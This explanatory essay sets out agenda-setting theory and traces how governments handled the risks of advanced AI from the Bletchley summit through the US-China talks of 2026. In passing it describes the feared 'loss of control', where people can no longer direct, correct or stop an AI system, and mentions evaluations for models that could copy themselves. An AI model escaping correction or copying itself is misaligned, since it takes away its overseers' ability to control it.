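# Why the risks of advanced AI have been slow to become a diplomatic priority, and what could change that

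## What it means for a technology to be on the diplomatic agenda

The diplomatic agenda consists of the matters governments take up with one another through official channels such as embassies, summits, treaty conferences and United Nations bodies. Trade, borders, debt and nuclear weapons have been on it for generations, while the risks of artificial intelligence are a recent addition. For several years leaders named those risks in speeches and joint declarations but negotiated very little about them. That changed in part in 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about AI and on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Observers disagree about why it took so long. Some think governments lacked the understanding and the means to act. Others think the leading states would rather compete, or that most countries had more pressing concerns. Judging between these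 views requires some idea of what it means for an issue to be on the agenda and how issues get there.

*Advanced AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors, so the systems it covers change from year to year. Many official documents call it "frontier AI", and the US government has favoured "superintelligence" since September 2026. A *near-term harm* is damage that existing AI systems already do or plainly could do, such as fraud, biased decisions, cyberattacks or deepfakes (fabricated images and recordings of real people). A *long-term concern* is a severe risk that people expect mainly from more capable systems. The most commonly raised is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. These labels are customary rather than precise, and some researchers object to them. For example, a "long-term" concern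 could come true within a few years, or never.

### Four degrees of standing

People say an issue is on the diplomatic agenda whether one president raises it once or two hundred negotiators work on it for a decade. The scale below distinguishes four degrees of diplomatic attention. It is a working tool for comparing cases, not an established measure in political science.

| Degree | What governments do | Observable sign | Example |
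|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Name the matter in speeches or declarations | The words appear in a text, and no meeting on the subject follows | Ronald Reagan's remark to the UN General Assembly in 1987 that an alien threat would make the world's differences vanish |
| Discussed | Give the matter its own meetings | A date, a venue and officials whose job is this subject | The first Geneva meetings on autonomous weapons, from 2014, which had no mandate to draft rules |
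| Negotiated | Bargain over commitments | A draft text with disputed passages, or an exchange of offers | The UN talks on a plastics treaty, which opened in 2022 |
| Prioritised | Give up other interests for it | A government bears a visible cost elsewhere | The European Union's decision in 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil, in order to press Iran over its nuclear programme |

The distinction between discussing a technology and negotiating over it is the hardest to draw in practice. Officials sometimes call real bargaining "consultations" to avoid looking committed, and sometimes call a general exchange of views "talks" to appear active. The name is therefore a less reliable guide than whether a delegation could promise something its government would not otherwise have done.

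Priority is hard to judge because leaders call many things their top priority, and they can do so without giving anything up. The embargo on Iranian oil is a useful example because it required a clear sacrifice. Greece, Italy and Spain all relied on Iranian crude, and Greece was in the middle of a debt crisis. If no government has given anything up for an issue, it is safer to assume the lower degree.

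An issue's priority can also differ between governments. Two powerful states may negotiate over an issue that most other governments have only mentioned, and a group of small states may care intensely about one that powerful states refuse to discuss.

An issue can be on the diplomatic agenda even if negotiations fail. Governments had plainly been negotiating over plastics, for example, even though the August 2025 session in Geneva that was meant to finalize a treaty ended without one. Ministers can also sign a declaration that commits them to nothing after very little bargaining. So neither the lack of a treaty nor a signing ceremony is good evidence of how seriously governments take a technology.

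### How a matter gets there

Much of the theory comes from the study of domestic politics, chiefly American. Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, asked why a grievance such as pollution can lie dormant for years and then become a fierce controversy, although its basis has existed all along. To explain this, they distinguished two kinds of agenda. The *systemic* agenda is the broad set of controversies that a community accepts as legitimate matters of concern. An *institutional* agenda is the list of concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration, such as a court's docket or a legislature's calendar. Cobb, Ross and Ross (1976), in *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process*, later used the term "public agenda" for the issues that compete for the public's attention. They argued that groups with little access to decision makers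 have to get their issue onto the public agenda before it can reach the formal, or institutional, agenda.

According to Cobb and Elder, institutional agendas always lag behind the wider one, and the lag grows in times of depression, war and technological change. This is partly because any organisation can attend to only so much. Decision makers also favour old business, meaning unsettled items and those that come up for periodic revision. The US Congress, for example, kept returning to medical care through the 1950s and early 1960s until it passed a law. A new issue therefore needs a supporter among the people who control the agenda, and those people make trades, each agreeing to consider the other's issue. Diplomats do something similar through *issue linkage*, where a government makes agreement on one matter depend on concessions in another.

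Cobb and Elder borrowed the word "nondecision" for the ways powerful people suppress a demand before it reaches anyone who would have to accept or refuse it. Nondecisions are hard to study because they leave few records.

Applying Cobb and Elder's work to diplomacy needs some care, because they wrote about a single country with parties and voters, and an international conference has no electorate. But the bias towards old business probably carries over well, because arms treaties expire, trade disputes recur, and each already has officials who work on nothing else.

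John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) focuses more on timing. It describes three streams of activity, summarized here from *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The problem stream holds the troubles competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream holds proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and how elected officials read the public mood. The streams come together and open a *policy window* when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and those in power have a motive to adopt it.

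Windows for policy change are short. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the demand for it does. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them. Even a serious scare about a new technology can therefore easily produce only speeches, because no government had a proposal ready.

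Statistics can push a problem up the agenda, as can reports that an existing programme is failing, but Kingdon thought these were often too weak without a crisis or disaster. He called such an event a *focusing event*, though he also applied the term to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the definition in 1997. According to DeLeo and colleagues, he defined a potential focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The actual or possible harm is concentrated in a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

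Two details of this definition matter for AI. An event that only reveals the possibility of future harm can qualify, so a near miss might serve as well as a catastrophe. And Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract, or what that attention will lead to. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field. Afterwards, interest groups often fight to widen the issue or to contain it. Focusing events don't always lead to new rules. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings in the United States draw intense attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research that single events tend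 not to open policy windows, which open instead as experience of a problem builds up.

The concept of a focusing event is hard to apply to slow disasters. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19, despite its effect on Congress and the press, was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it was not sudden, experts had expected it, and it was not confined to one place. Others use the term more freely, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example. The dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether harms that accumulate can have the same effect as a sudden shock. DeLeo and colleagues allow that they can if they accumulate fast enough, as cases did in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

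Experts can also move a technology up the diplomatic agenda, even before anything has gone wrong. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international policy coordination, argued that when officials do not understand the technical side of a problem, they turn to specialists to help them decide what their country's interests are. He defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field who meet four conditions. They share values that give them a reason to act. They share beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would lead to which results. They apply the same tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and they are engaged in a common policy enterprise. They need not be natural scientists, but a group of eminent people who share a worry and disagree about its causes would not meet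 the definition.

The mechanism starts with uncertainty. Besides guessing what rivals intended, governments facing the danger of nuclear war or a suspected threat to the ozone layer needed to understand how the problem worked and what each course of action would lead to. Specialists who can explain this may tell officials where the national interest lies, or describe the problem so that officials can work it out themselves. If the same network of specialists advises several governments, those governments' policies start to converge. The network's influence lasts when its members take posts in ministries and international secretariats.

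G. John Ikenberry, who contributed to the issue, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and concluded that experts could agree only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. Haas likewise accepted that how far states follow such networks depends heavily on how power is distributed among those states. In *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2013) added that these communities have varying degrees of influence rather than simply existing or not, which makes the idea more realistic but also harder to refute.

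In the last of the classic accounts, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue through a speech act. Someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or some other valued thing, and on that ground claims the right to take measures that normal politics would not allow. They called this process *securitisation* and looked for it in five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

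Securitisation may not be the quickest way onto the diplomatic agenda, because a state can take exceptional measures alone, such as secrecy, export bans or a crash programme of its own. A government can therefore treat a technology as a matter of survival at home without proposing anything to other governments. Duygulu Elcim (2015), in *The Effects of Using Security Frames on Global Agenda Setting*, noted that some campaigners and scholars assume that calling a problem a security threat helps to persuade states to act, but that few had examined this assumption.

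### The issues that never arrive

A serious problem may never get a hearing, even with good evidence behind it, and all these accounts risk obscuring that by making the process look fairer than it is. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has spent much of her career studying such neglected problems. Her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) draws on surveys, focus groups and the websites of advocacy networks to examine how campaigners for human rights, disarmament and humanitarian protection choose among the many causes people bring to them. She found that merit only partly explains their choices. A few well-connected organisations act as hubs, and a cause that none of them adopts has little prospect of reaching governments through the network.

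Autonomous weapons illustrate the pattern. Carpenter recounts in *The Politics of Advocacy* (World Politics Review) that people lobbied the leading organisations about such weapons for years after 2004 and got little response. Then Human Rights Watch, one of these organisations, took the lead around 2012, and groups that had avoided the subject readily joined. The weapons did not yet exist, and the public had barely heard of them. Meanwhile, there was no comparable effort to ban depleted uranium munitions, which critics blamed for harming the health of thousands of people in conflict zones.

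How the hubs choose is only partly understood. In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) asked practitioners about this in focus groups. The participants named five sets of factors, including the qualities of the people promoting a cause and the wider political context. But when they judged specific candidate issues, they kept returning to two of the five, the attributes of the issue itself and the relations among organisations in the network. This evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts, which may be a little too favourable to them. It also concerns advocacy groups rather than foreign ministries, and a great power can raise an issue without campaigners' approval. Still, the hubs play roughly the same role for campaigners that Cobb and Elder's guardians of the formal agenda play for legislators.

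Studying only the technologies that reached the diplomatic agenda can mislead researchers about how they got there. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observed that campaigns since the early 1990s had secured bans on particular weapons, while at least as many comparable weapons had escaped scrutiny altogether. A researcher who studied only the banned weapons and found visible victims and tireless campaigners in every case could not conclude that these bring about bans, because the neglected weapons may have had both. Drawing lessons for AI from the ozone treaty or nuclear arms control carries the same risk, because for each danger that governments took up there may be another, just as grave, that they left alone.

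## How far advanced AI has come in diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have handled the risks of advanced AI very differently from AI in general. The claim that AI governance has not reached the diplomatic agenda usually conflates the two. AI in general includes the trade in computer chips, the use of AI by armed forces, and the wish of poorer countries to share in the benefits. The risks of advanced AI are narrower, chiefly loss of control, the help that powerful systems could give to attackers, and accidents that spread across borders. A meeting "on AI" therefore proves little until it is clear what the delegates went there to discuss.

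### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, whether by intent or by accident, and promised to keep meeting and to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers. They did not agree to any restrictions. Still, ministers had travelled to a meeting held solely on this subject, so Bletchley counts as "discussed" rather than "mentioned".

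Britain and South Korea hosted the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement agreeing to work on risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability beyond which a model would pose severe dangers without safeguards. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. The firmest promises came from sixteen companies, which pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Their pledge created no new obligation between governments.

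France changed the summit's name and much of its content. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, ended with investment announcements worth more than a hundred billion, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to criticise "hand-wringing about safety", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Some sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which omitted the thresholds from Seoul. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance had warned against rules that would strangle the technology, while the British government complained that the statement included too little on global governance and national security.

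India took its turn as host in February 2026 with the AI Impact Summit. More than eighty countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and the United States was back among them, alongside China. The declaration was a collection of voluntary initiatives, which may be why so many governments could endorse it.

Over four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the theme moved from safety to action and then to impact. Kraus sees the same shift in the institutes that governments founded to test advanced models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against foreign regulation of US technology. The British change is weaker evidence of a retreat than Kraus suggests, because dropping bias and freedom of speech from the institute's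 work arguably left it more focused on severe dangers. Kraus also lists exceptions from 2025, such as joint testing by several institutes and a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, which show that specialists kept discussing the risks of advanced AI after the subject had faded from the leaders' texts.

### The G7's turn towards benefits

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, went through a similar change. Kraus traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its documents to a 1982 address by French President François Mitterrand, after which the phrase almost disappeared until 2016. The group's statements over the next few years were mostly enthusiastic, with some attention to bias, privacy and security.

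After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The code includes evaluations for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves, so its drafters clearly considered severe risks. It is much less clear that the governments conceded anything to one another, since the code gives guidance to companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said it drew heavily on commitments leading companies had already made there.

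The G7's attention to risk lasted through the Italian presidency of 2024, when Pope Francis called at the leaders' summit for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A year later in Alberta, Canada, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". They were mainly concerned that AI would strain power grids and that some people would miss out on the technology. Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration but not all of it, since France had already turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023.

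The summit at Évian, France, on 15–17 June 2026 gave AI more prominence but did not fully reverse that turn. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, and the leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with them over a working lunch. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders adopted nine declarations, one of them a call for a safer digital space for minors. That declaration covers age-appropriate chatbots and measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, both of which address near-term harms. The other AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and only the last of these comes close to the risks of advanced AI. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, although ministers had updated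 its reporting framework only a month earlier.

### Speeches and texts at the United Nations

Leaders address the UN General Assembly each September in its General Debate, and the number of speeches that mention AI is a rough measure of its diplomatic standing. In 2023, 39 speeches mentioned it, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78*, which the training and research organisation Diplo compiled with its own AI system. That is about one in five of the roughly 190 delegations that speak in the debate. Diplo found a sharp rise from 2022 and attributed it mainly to ChatGPT. Slightly more speeches, 44, mentioned digital development, and all digital subjects together made up only 2.51 per cent of the words.

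A single year's figure cannot show a trend, and even a full series would leave out most of what matters. Just Security, a law and policy forum, described AI as a key topic of the 2024 speeches, in a week dominated by climate and the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. President Biden said there might be no greater test of leadership than how governments dealt with AI. Brazil's President Lula objected to an "oligopoly of knowledge", and the president of Malawi to the unfair advantages that AI gave some nations. All of these count as mentions of AI, though Lula and the Malawian president were worried about exclusion from the technology more than about its dangers. Donald Trump's speech in September 2026, in which he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, would count too. A tally also gives the United States the same weight as a country with no AI industry, and it doesn't show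 whether either did anything afterwards.

Negotiated texts are better evidence. In September 2024 the Assembly's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Governments also negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Just Security calls the first legally binding global treaty on AI. Kraus notes that the United States sought exemptions for private companies before it signed. A government that tries to narrow an obligation is taking it seriously, so this was real bargaining. But most of the bargaining concerned rights, access and inclusion, and little of it concerned loss of control.

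### The Security Council

In July 2023 Britain convened the Security Council, the UN body that can bind all member states, for its first meeting on the risks of AI. China's delegate said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting in December 2024.

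South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate on AI at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told members that researchers still did not know how to guarantee that AI systems would act safely. Much of the discussion was about other issues, including autonomous weapons, which several leaders raised. Pakistan's defence minister cited the use of autonomous munitions in recent regional clashes. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Panama wanted a global framework for transparency and accountability, but the United States opposed centralised control.

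The meeting of 23 September 2026 dealt more directly with the risks of advanced AI. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The speakers included the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Arab News reported that Amodei told the Council AI could threaten all of humanity if people managed it badly. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate. Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent".

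At the meeting, people who build the technology publicly warned the Council. Such testimony doesn't oblige anyone to act. To create obligations, the Council must pass a resolution, which takes nine votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. The Arab News report, published before the members spoke, does not mention a draft. Any draft would have had poor prospects, because Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States would encourage AI and "not rein it in".

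The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the country in the chair usually picks a theme for a high-level event. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each chose AI. Those four meetings in four years show sustained interest among a handful of governments, but they don't prove that the Council as a whole had taken up the matter. The risks of advanced AI therefore rank as "discussed" in the Council, with no sign of bargaining.

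### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China have moved further than anything at the UN, though they began badly. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should meet about AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to US restrictions on technology. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

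In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached one understanding, that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It probably didn't require either country to change its plans, but both leaders had accepted a limit on a military use of AI, and the White House published the understanding.

Trump met Xi three times in the spring and autumn of 2026, first in Beijing in May. The best-documented results of the Beijing summit were two commercial bodies, a Board of Trade to arrange tariff cuts and a Board of Investment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) credits the Beijing summit and the next one, in Washington, jointly with an agreement to improve communication on AI risks.

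On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China did not immediately say whether it accepted. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

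The talks took place during a round of economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent's counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the two already led their countries' trade talks. The two governments thus added AI to existing negotiations, much as Cobb and Elder's account of crowded agendas would predict. Keeping chips out of the talks probably made agreement easier, but it also removed the concession China most wanted, which was the most obvious thing the US could have offered in exchange for a stronger promise on safety.

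Xi came to Washington days later, and the governments announced the outcome on 25 and 26 September. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same two items from China's side.

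The two governments differed over terminology and over what their leaders wanted. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the Chinese announcement kept "AI". Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi's public remarks were more cautious. He called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

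The AI items look less concrete than others in the same package. China was to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years, and the countries had agreed on better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction. Anyone can later check whether the coal arrived, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit but reported that analysts valued its new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

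Progress after that was slow. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue would advance at the leaders' next meeting and that he expected the sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most promising item on his list because such testing bears directly on the risks of advanced AI. But less than a week later the incident channel was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing people who had spoken to Reuters, reported that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

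### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Korea Times had taken the promised November exchange on AI to mean this meeting. If that is right, the AI dialogue's first scheduled meeting was part of a short conversation in which the presidents also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran.

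The best-known result concerns military AI and rests on Bessent's word. He told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In his remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would leave out many smaller ones. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that he welcomed the idea, but said commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defined which decisions humans must make.

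*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relies on Xinhua, reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is broad enough to fit many other accounts too. The Shenzhen understanding reaches much further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the White House wrote down the Lima understanding, so the Shenzhen one is easier to deny for now.

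Trump and Xi also differed in public. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The dispute over chips continued regardless. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, Britain and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which included joint action against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The next day the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese firms had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The US government was evidently willing to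 irritate Beijing over chips three days before a summit, and it did not delay the new rule to win concessions on AI safety.

By early December there was little to add. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) listed UN reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and international courts as the main topics of a joint statement by Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, but not AI. It also described working channels between the US and China in an older field, military communication. Defence officials from the two countries held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and a maritime working group spent three days in Shanghai discussing unsafe encounters at sea. Trump and Xi had yet to hold their fourth meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

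### Testing the claim

The table places the main steps on the four degrees. Some of these placements are open to argument, especially for the incident channel.

| Step | Subject | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) summits | Risks of advanced AI | Discussed |
| Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) summits | Mainly AI in general | Discussed; risks of advanced AI little more than mentioned |
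| G7 statement in Alberta (2025) | Economic benefits | Discussed; risks of advanced AI barely mentioned |
| G7 summit at Évian (2026) | Child safety, supply chains, incidents | Discussed |
| Speeches in the UN General Debate | Both | Mentioned |
| Council of Europe convention, Global Digital Compact (2024) | Mainly AI in general | Negotiated |
| Security Council meetings (2023–2026) | Both, with more on advanced AI in 2026 | Discussed |
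| US-China talks in Geneva (2024) | Both | Discussed |
| Lima understanding on nuclear weapons (2024) | Military use | Negotiated, narrowly |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | Risks and benefits of AI | Discussed |
| US-China incident channel (September 2026) | Mainly risks of advanced AI | Negotiated, at the low end |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Military use | Negotiated, if Bessent's account is right |
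| US chip controls | AI in general | Prioritised |

AI in general had become a diplomatic priority by 2024 at the latest. By then, diplomats had bargained over a treaty and a UN compact. Chips even meet the test for a priority, since the United States gives up sales to a very large market and accepts an ongoing dispute with China to restrict them. Its aim is to protect its lead in AI, however, and restricting chip exports does not make American models any safer.

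Governments have had the risks of advanced AI on their agenda since Bletchley, but they have been slow to negotiate over them. Leaders discussed the risks less in 2025, and bargaining between the leading powers over a specific arrangement became visible only in September 2026. The incident channel counts as negotiation because one government made an offer, the other accepted it, and each can now expect a warning that it had no claim to before. It barely counts, because nobody has published what would trigger a warning. If the channel never opens, it will be fairer to say that governments only discussed the risks.

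None of these steps shows a government giving up another interest to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Trump has said fairly directly that he does not intend to. Xi has spoken more warmly about cooperation, but China has not visibly given anything up either. The bargaining has also involved only the United States and China. Most other governments still do little more about these risks than mention them at the UN and discuss them at occasional summits.

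## The view that governments lack the understanding and the means

One explanation for the slow progress is that most governments don't know enough about advanced AI to worry about its risks, and couldn't do much about them if they did. On this view, most governments haven't weighed these risks against their other concerns, because few of the people who would do so have heard the case for worrying about them. The lack of understanding and the lack of means probably reinforce each other, because ministers who see no problem won't hire anyone to work on it, and without such staff they are unlikely to learn that there is one.

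### Officials who have never had the conversation

The argument about understanding comes mainly from people who brief policymakers for a living. They say that a lack of political will, rather than a lack of research, now holds back action on AI. Governments have been slow to require useful measures that already exist, such as outside testing of models, incident reporting and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so more ideas would change little. In their view, progress depends on whether between a hundred and a thousand ministers, advisers and senior officials come to believe that the problem is real.

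To see advanced AI as an urgent risk, an official has to hear that AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at almost everything, take this seriously, and think it could happen soon. The official also has to learn that the companies don't know how to guarantee control over the result. Anyone who misses one of these steps has a reason to work on something else. For example, an official who accepts the danger but expects it in 2060 will leave it to a successor. Advocates say many officials assume that the people who build these systems must know how to make them safe.

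Much of the evidence that policymakers lack understanding is testimony. One advocate who has spent two years meeting policymakers in international forums estimates that at least a third of them have not reached even the first stage of awareness. Public statements are easier to check. By mid-2026 about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Only a handful had done so in early 2023, and the number has doubled about every five and a half months. If that continues, ignorance won't explain congressional inaction for much longer.

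Written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance suggest that diplomats seldom hear about the gravest risks. Advocates who searched 1,534 submissions for exact phrases found mentions of existential risk in fewer than 1 per cent. Another reader, who used an AI model to check the meaning of each submission, found that 108 (7 per cent) raised loss of control or something close to it. The higher figure is more useful here, because people could lose control of an AI system without going extinct. Many of the submissions came from civil society groups, so they are better evidence of what diplomats hear than of what they think.

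Some groups deliberately avoid mentioning specific AI risks to officials. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, sent an international consultation a joint text that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who doubted the risk would dismiss the whole text.

The people making this argument stand to gain from it, as the more careful ones acknowledge. Many of them run organisations that brief politicians, which funders should support more if political will is the main obstacle. This doesn't make their counts wrong, but the estimate that a third of policymakers are unaware depends on one person's memory of meetings, which outsiders can't check.

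Others think officials have heard the case and reject it. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reported after the New Delhi summit that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI slightly impolite and see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. If so, the problem is distrust, and more briefings from people close to American companies could make it worse. Ball did persuade some sceptics in New Delhi, however.

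### Why interest fell after Bletchley

Government interest in the risks of advanced AI has fallen as well as risen, which this view does not easily explain. Officials presumably knew more about advanced AI at the Paris summit in early 2025 than at the Bletchley summit in late 2023, yet Paris gave its risks much less attention. Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, starts from this change in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, an essay for the publication Transformer. She suggests several possible causes, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI, none of which is a lack of information.

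Whittlestone thinks it is reasonable to assume that some people would care more if they knew more, but says this assumption has limits. Two of her three recommendations do not depend on it. One is to find measures that reduce AI risks and also serve goals governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power grids. The other is to have proposals ready for when interest returns, which fits Cairney and Zahariadis's point that policy windows are too short for anyone to start from scratch.

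A defender of the view could reply that a government loses understanding when the administration changes. The political appointees who had learned about AI risk under Biden left office in January 2025. In an older field, permanent staff and standing meetings would have preserved more of what they knew. This is a fair reply, but it can't account for everything. Vance was aware of AI safety as a topic when he told the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety".

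### What a small survey found

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed 17 people, including diplomats, policymakers, technical experts and staff of international organisations. When asked which resource gap most limited governments' ability to deal with AI risks in advance, respondents most often chose political prioritisation, followed closely by legal authority and funding.

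Their answers about barriers to cooperation fit this view less well. Two-thirds of the responses mentioned conflicting interests, especially between companies and governments. Respondents also repeatedly mentioned a lack of technical knowledge and shared concepts, so the survey gives some support to both explanations.

Some of the diplomats were less worried than the average respondent. On a ten-point scale, 82 per cent of all respondents rated their worry about catastrophic AI risks at six or more. A fifth said they had lowered their rating because they trusted governments' capacity to manage the risks, and all of them were diplomats. They may be complacent about a technology they don't understand, or they may know better than other people what governments can do. There were too few respondents to draw conclusions about the profession.

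Respondents ranked loss of control as the least severe of seven kinds of risk, and the use of AI in war as the most severe. Even so, 59 per cent rated the impact of loss of control as high or very high.

The survey asked for opinions and did not test knowledge. Ebner and colleagues also acknowledge that many people skipped the open questions and that those willing to take part may not have been typical. Still, most respondents were worried, so any lack of understanding probably lies less with such specialists than with the people they report to.

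### What older fields of diplomacy have

Even officials who are convinced of the risks need diplomatic channels for addressing them. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* describes a new university programme that supports diplomats working on AI. It says that diplomacy on advanced AI still lacks advantages that nuclear security, climate and trade built up over decades, including experienced practitioners, strong networks of experts, regular informal exchange, established venues and institutional memory. The programme exists to supply some of these, so its founders have an interest in having this diagnosis accepted.

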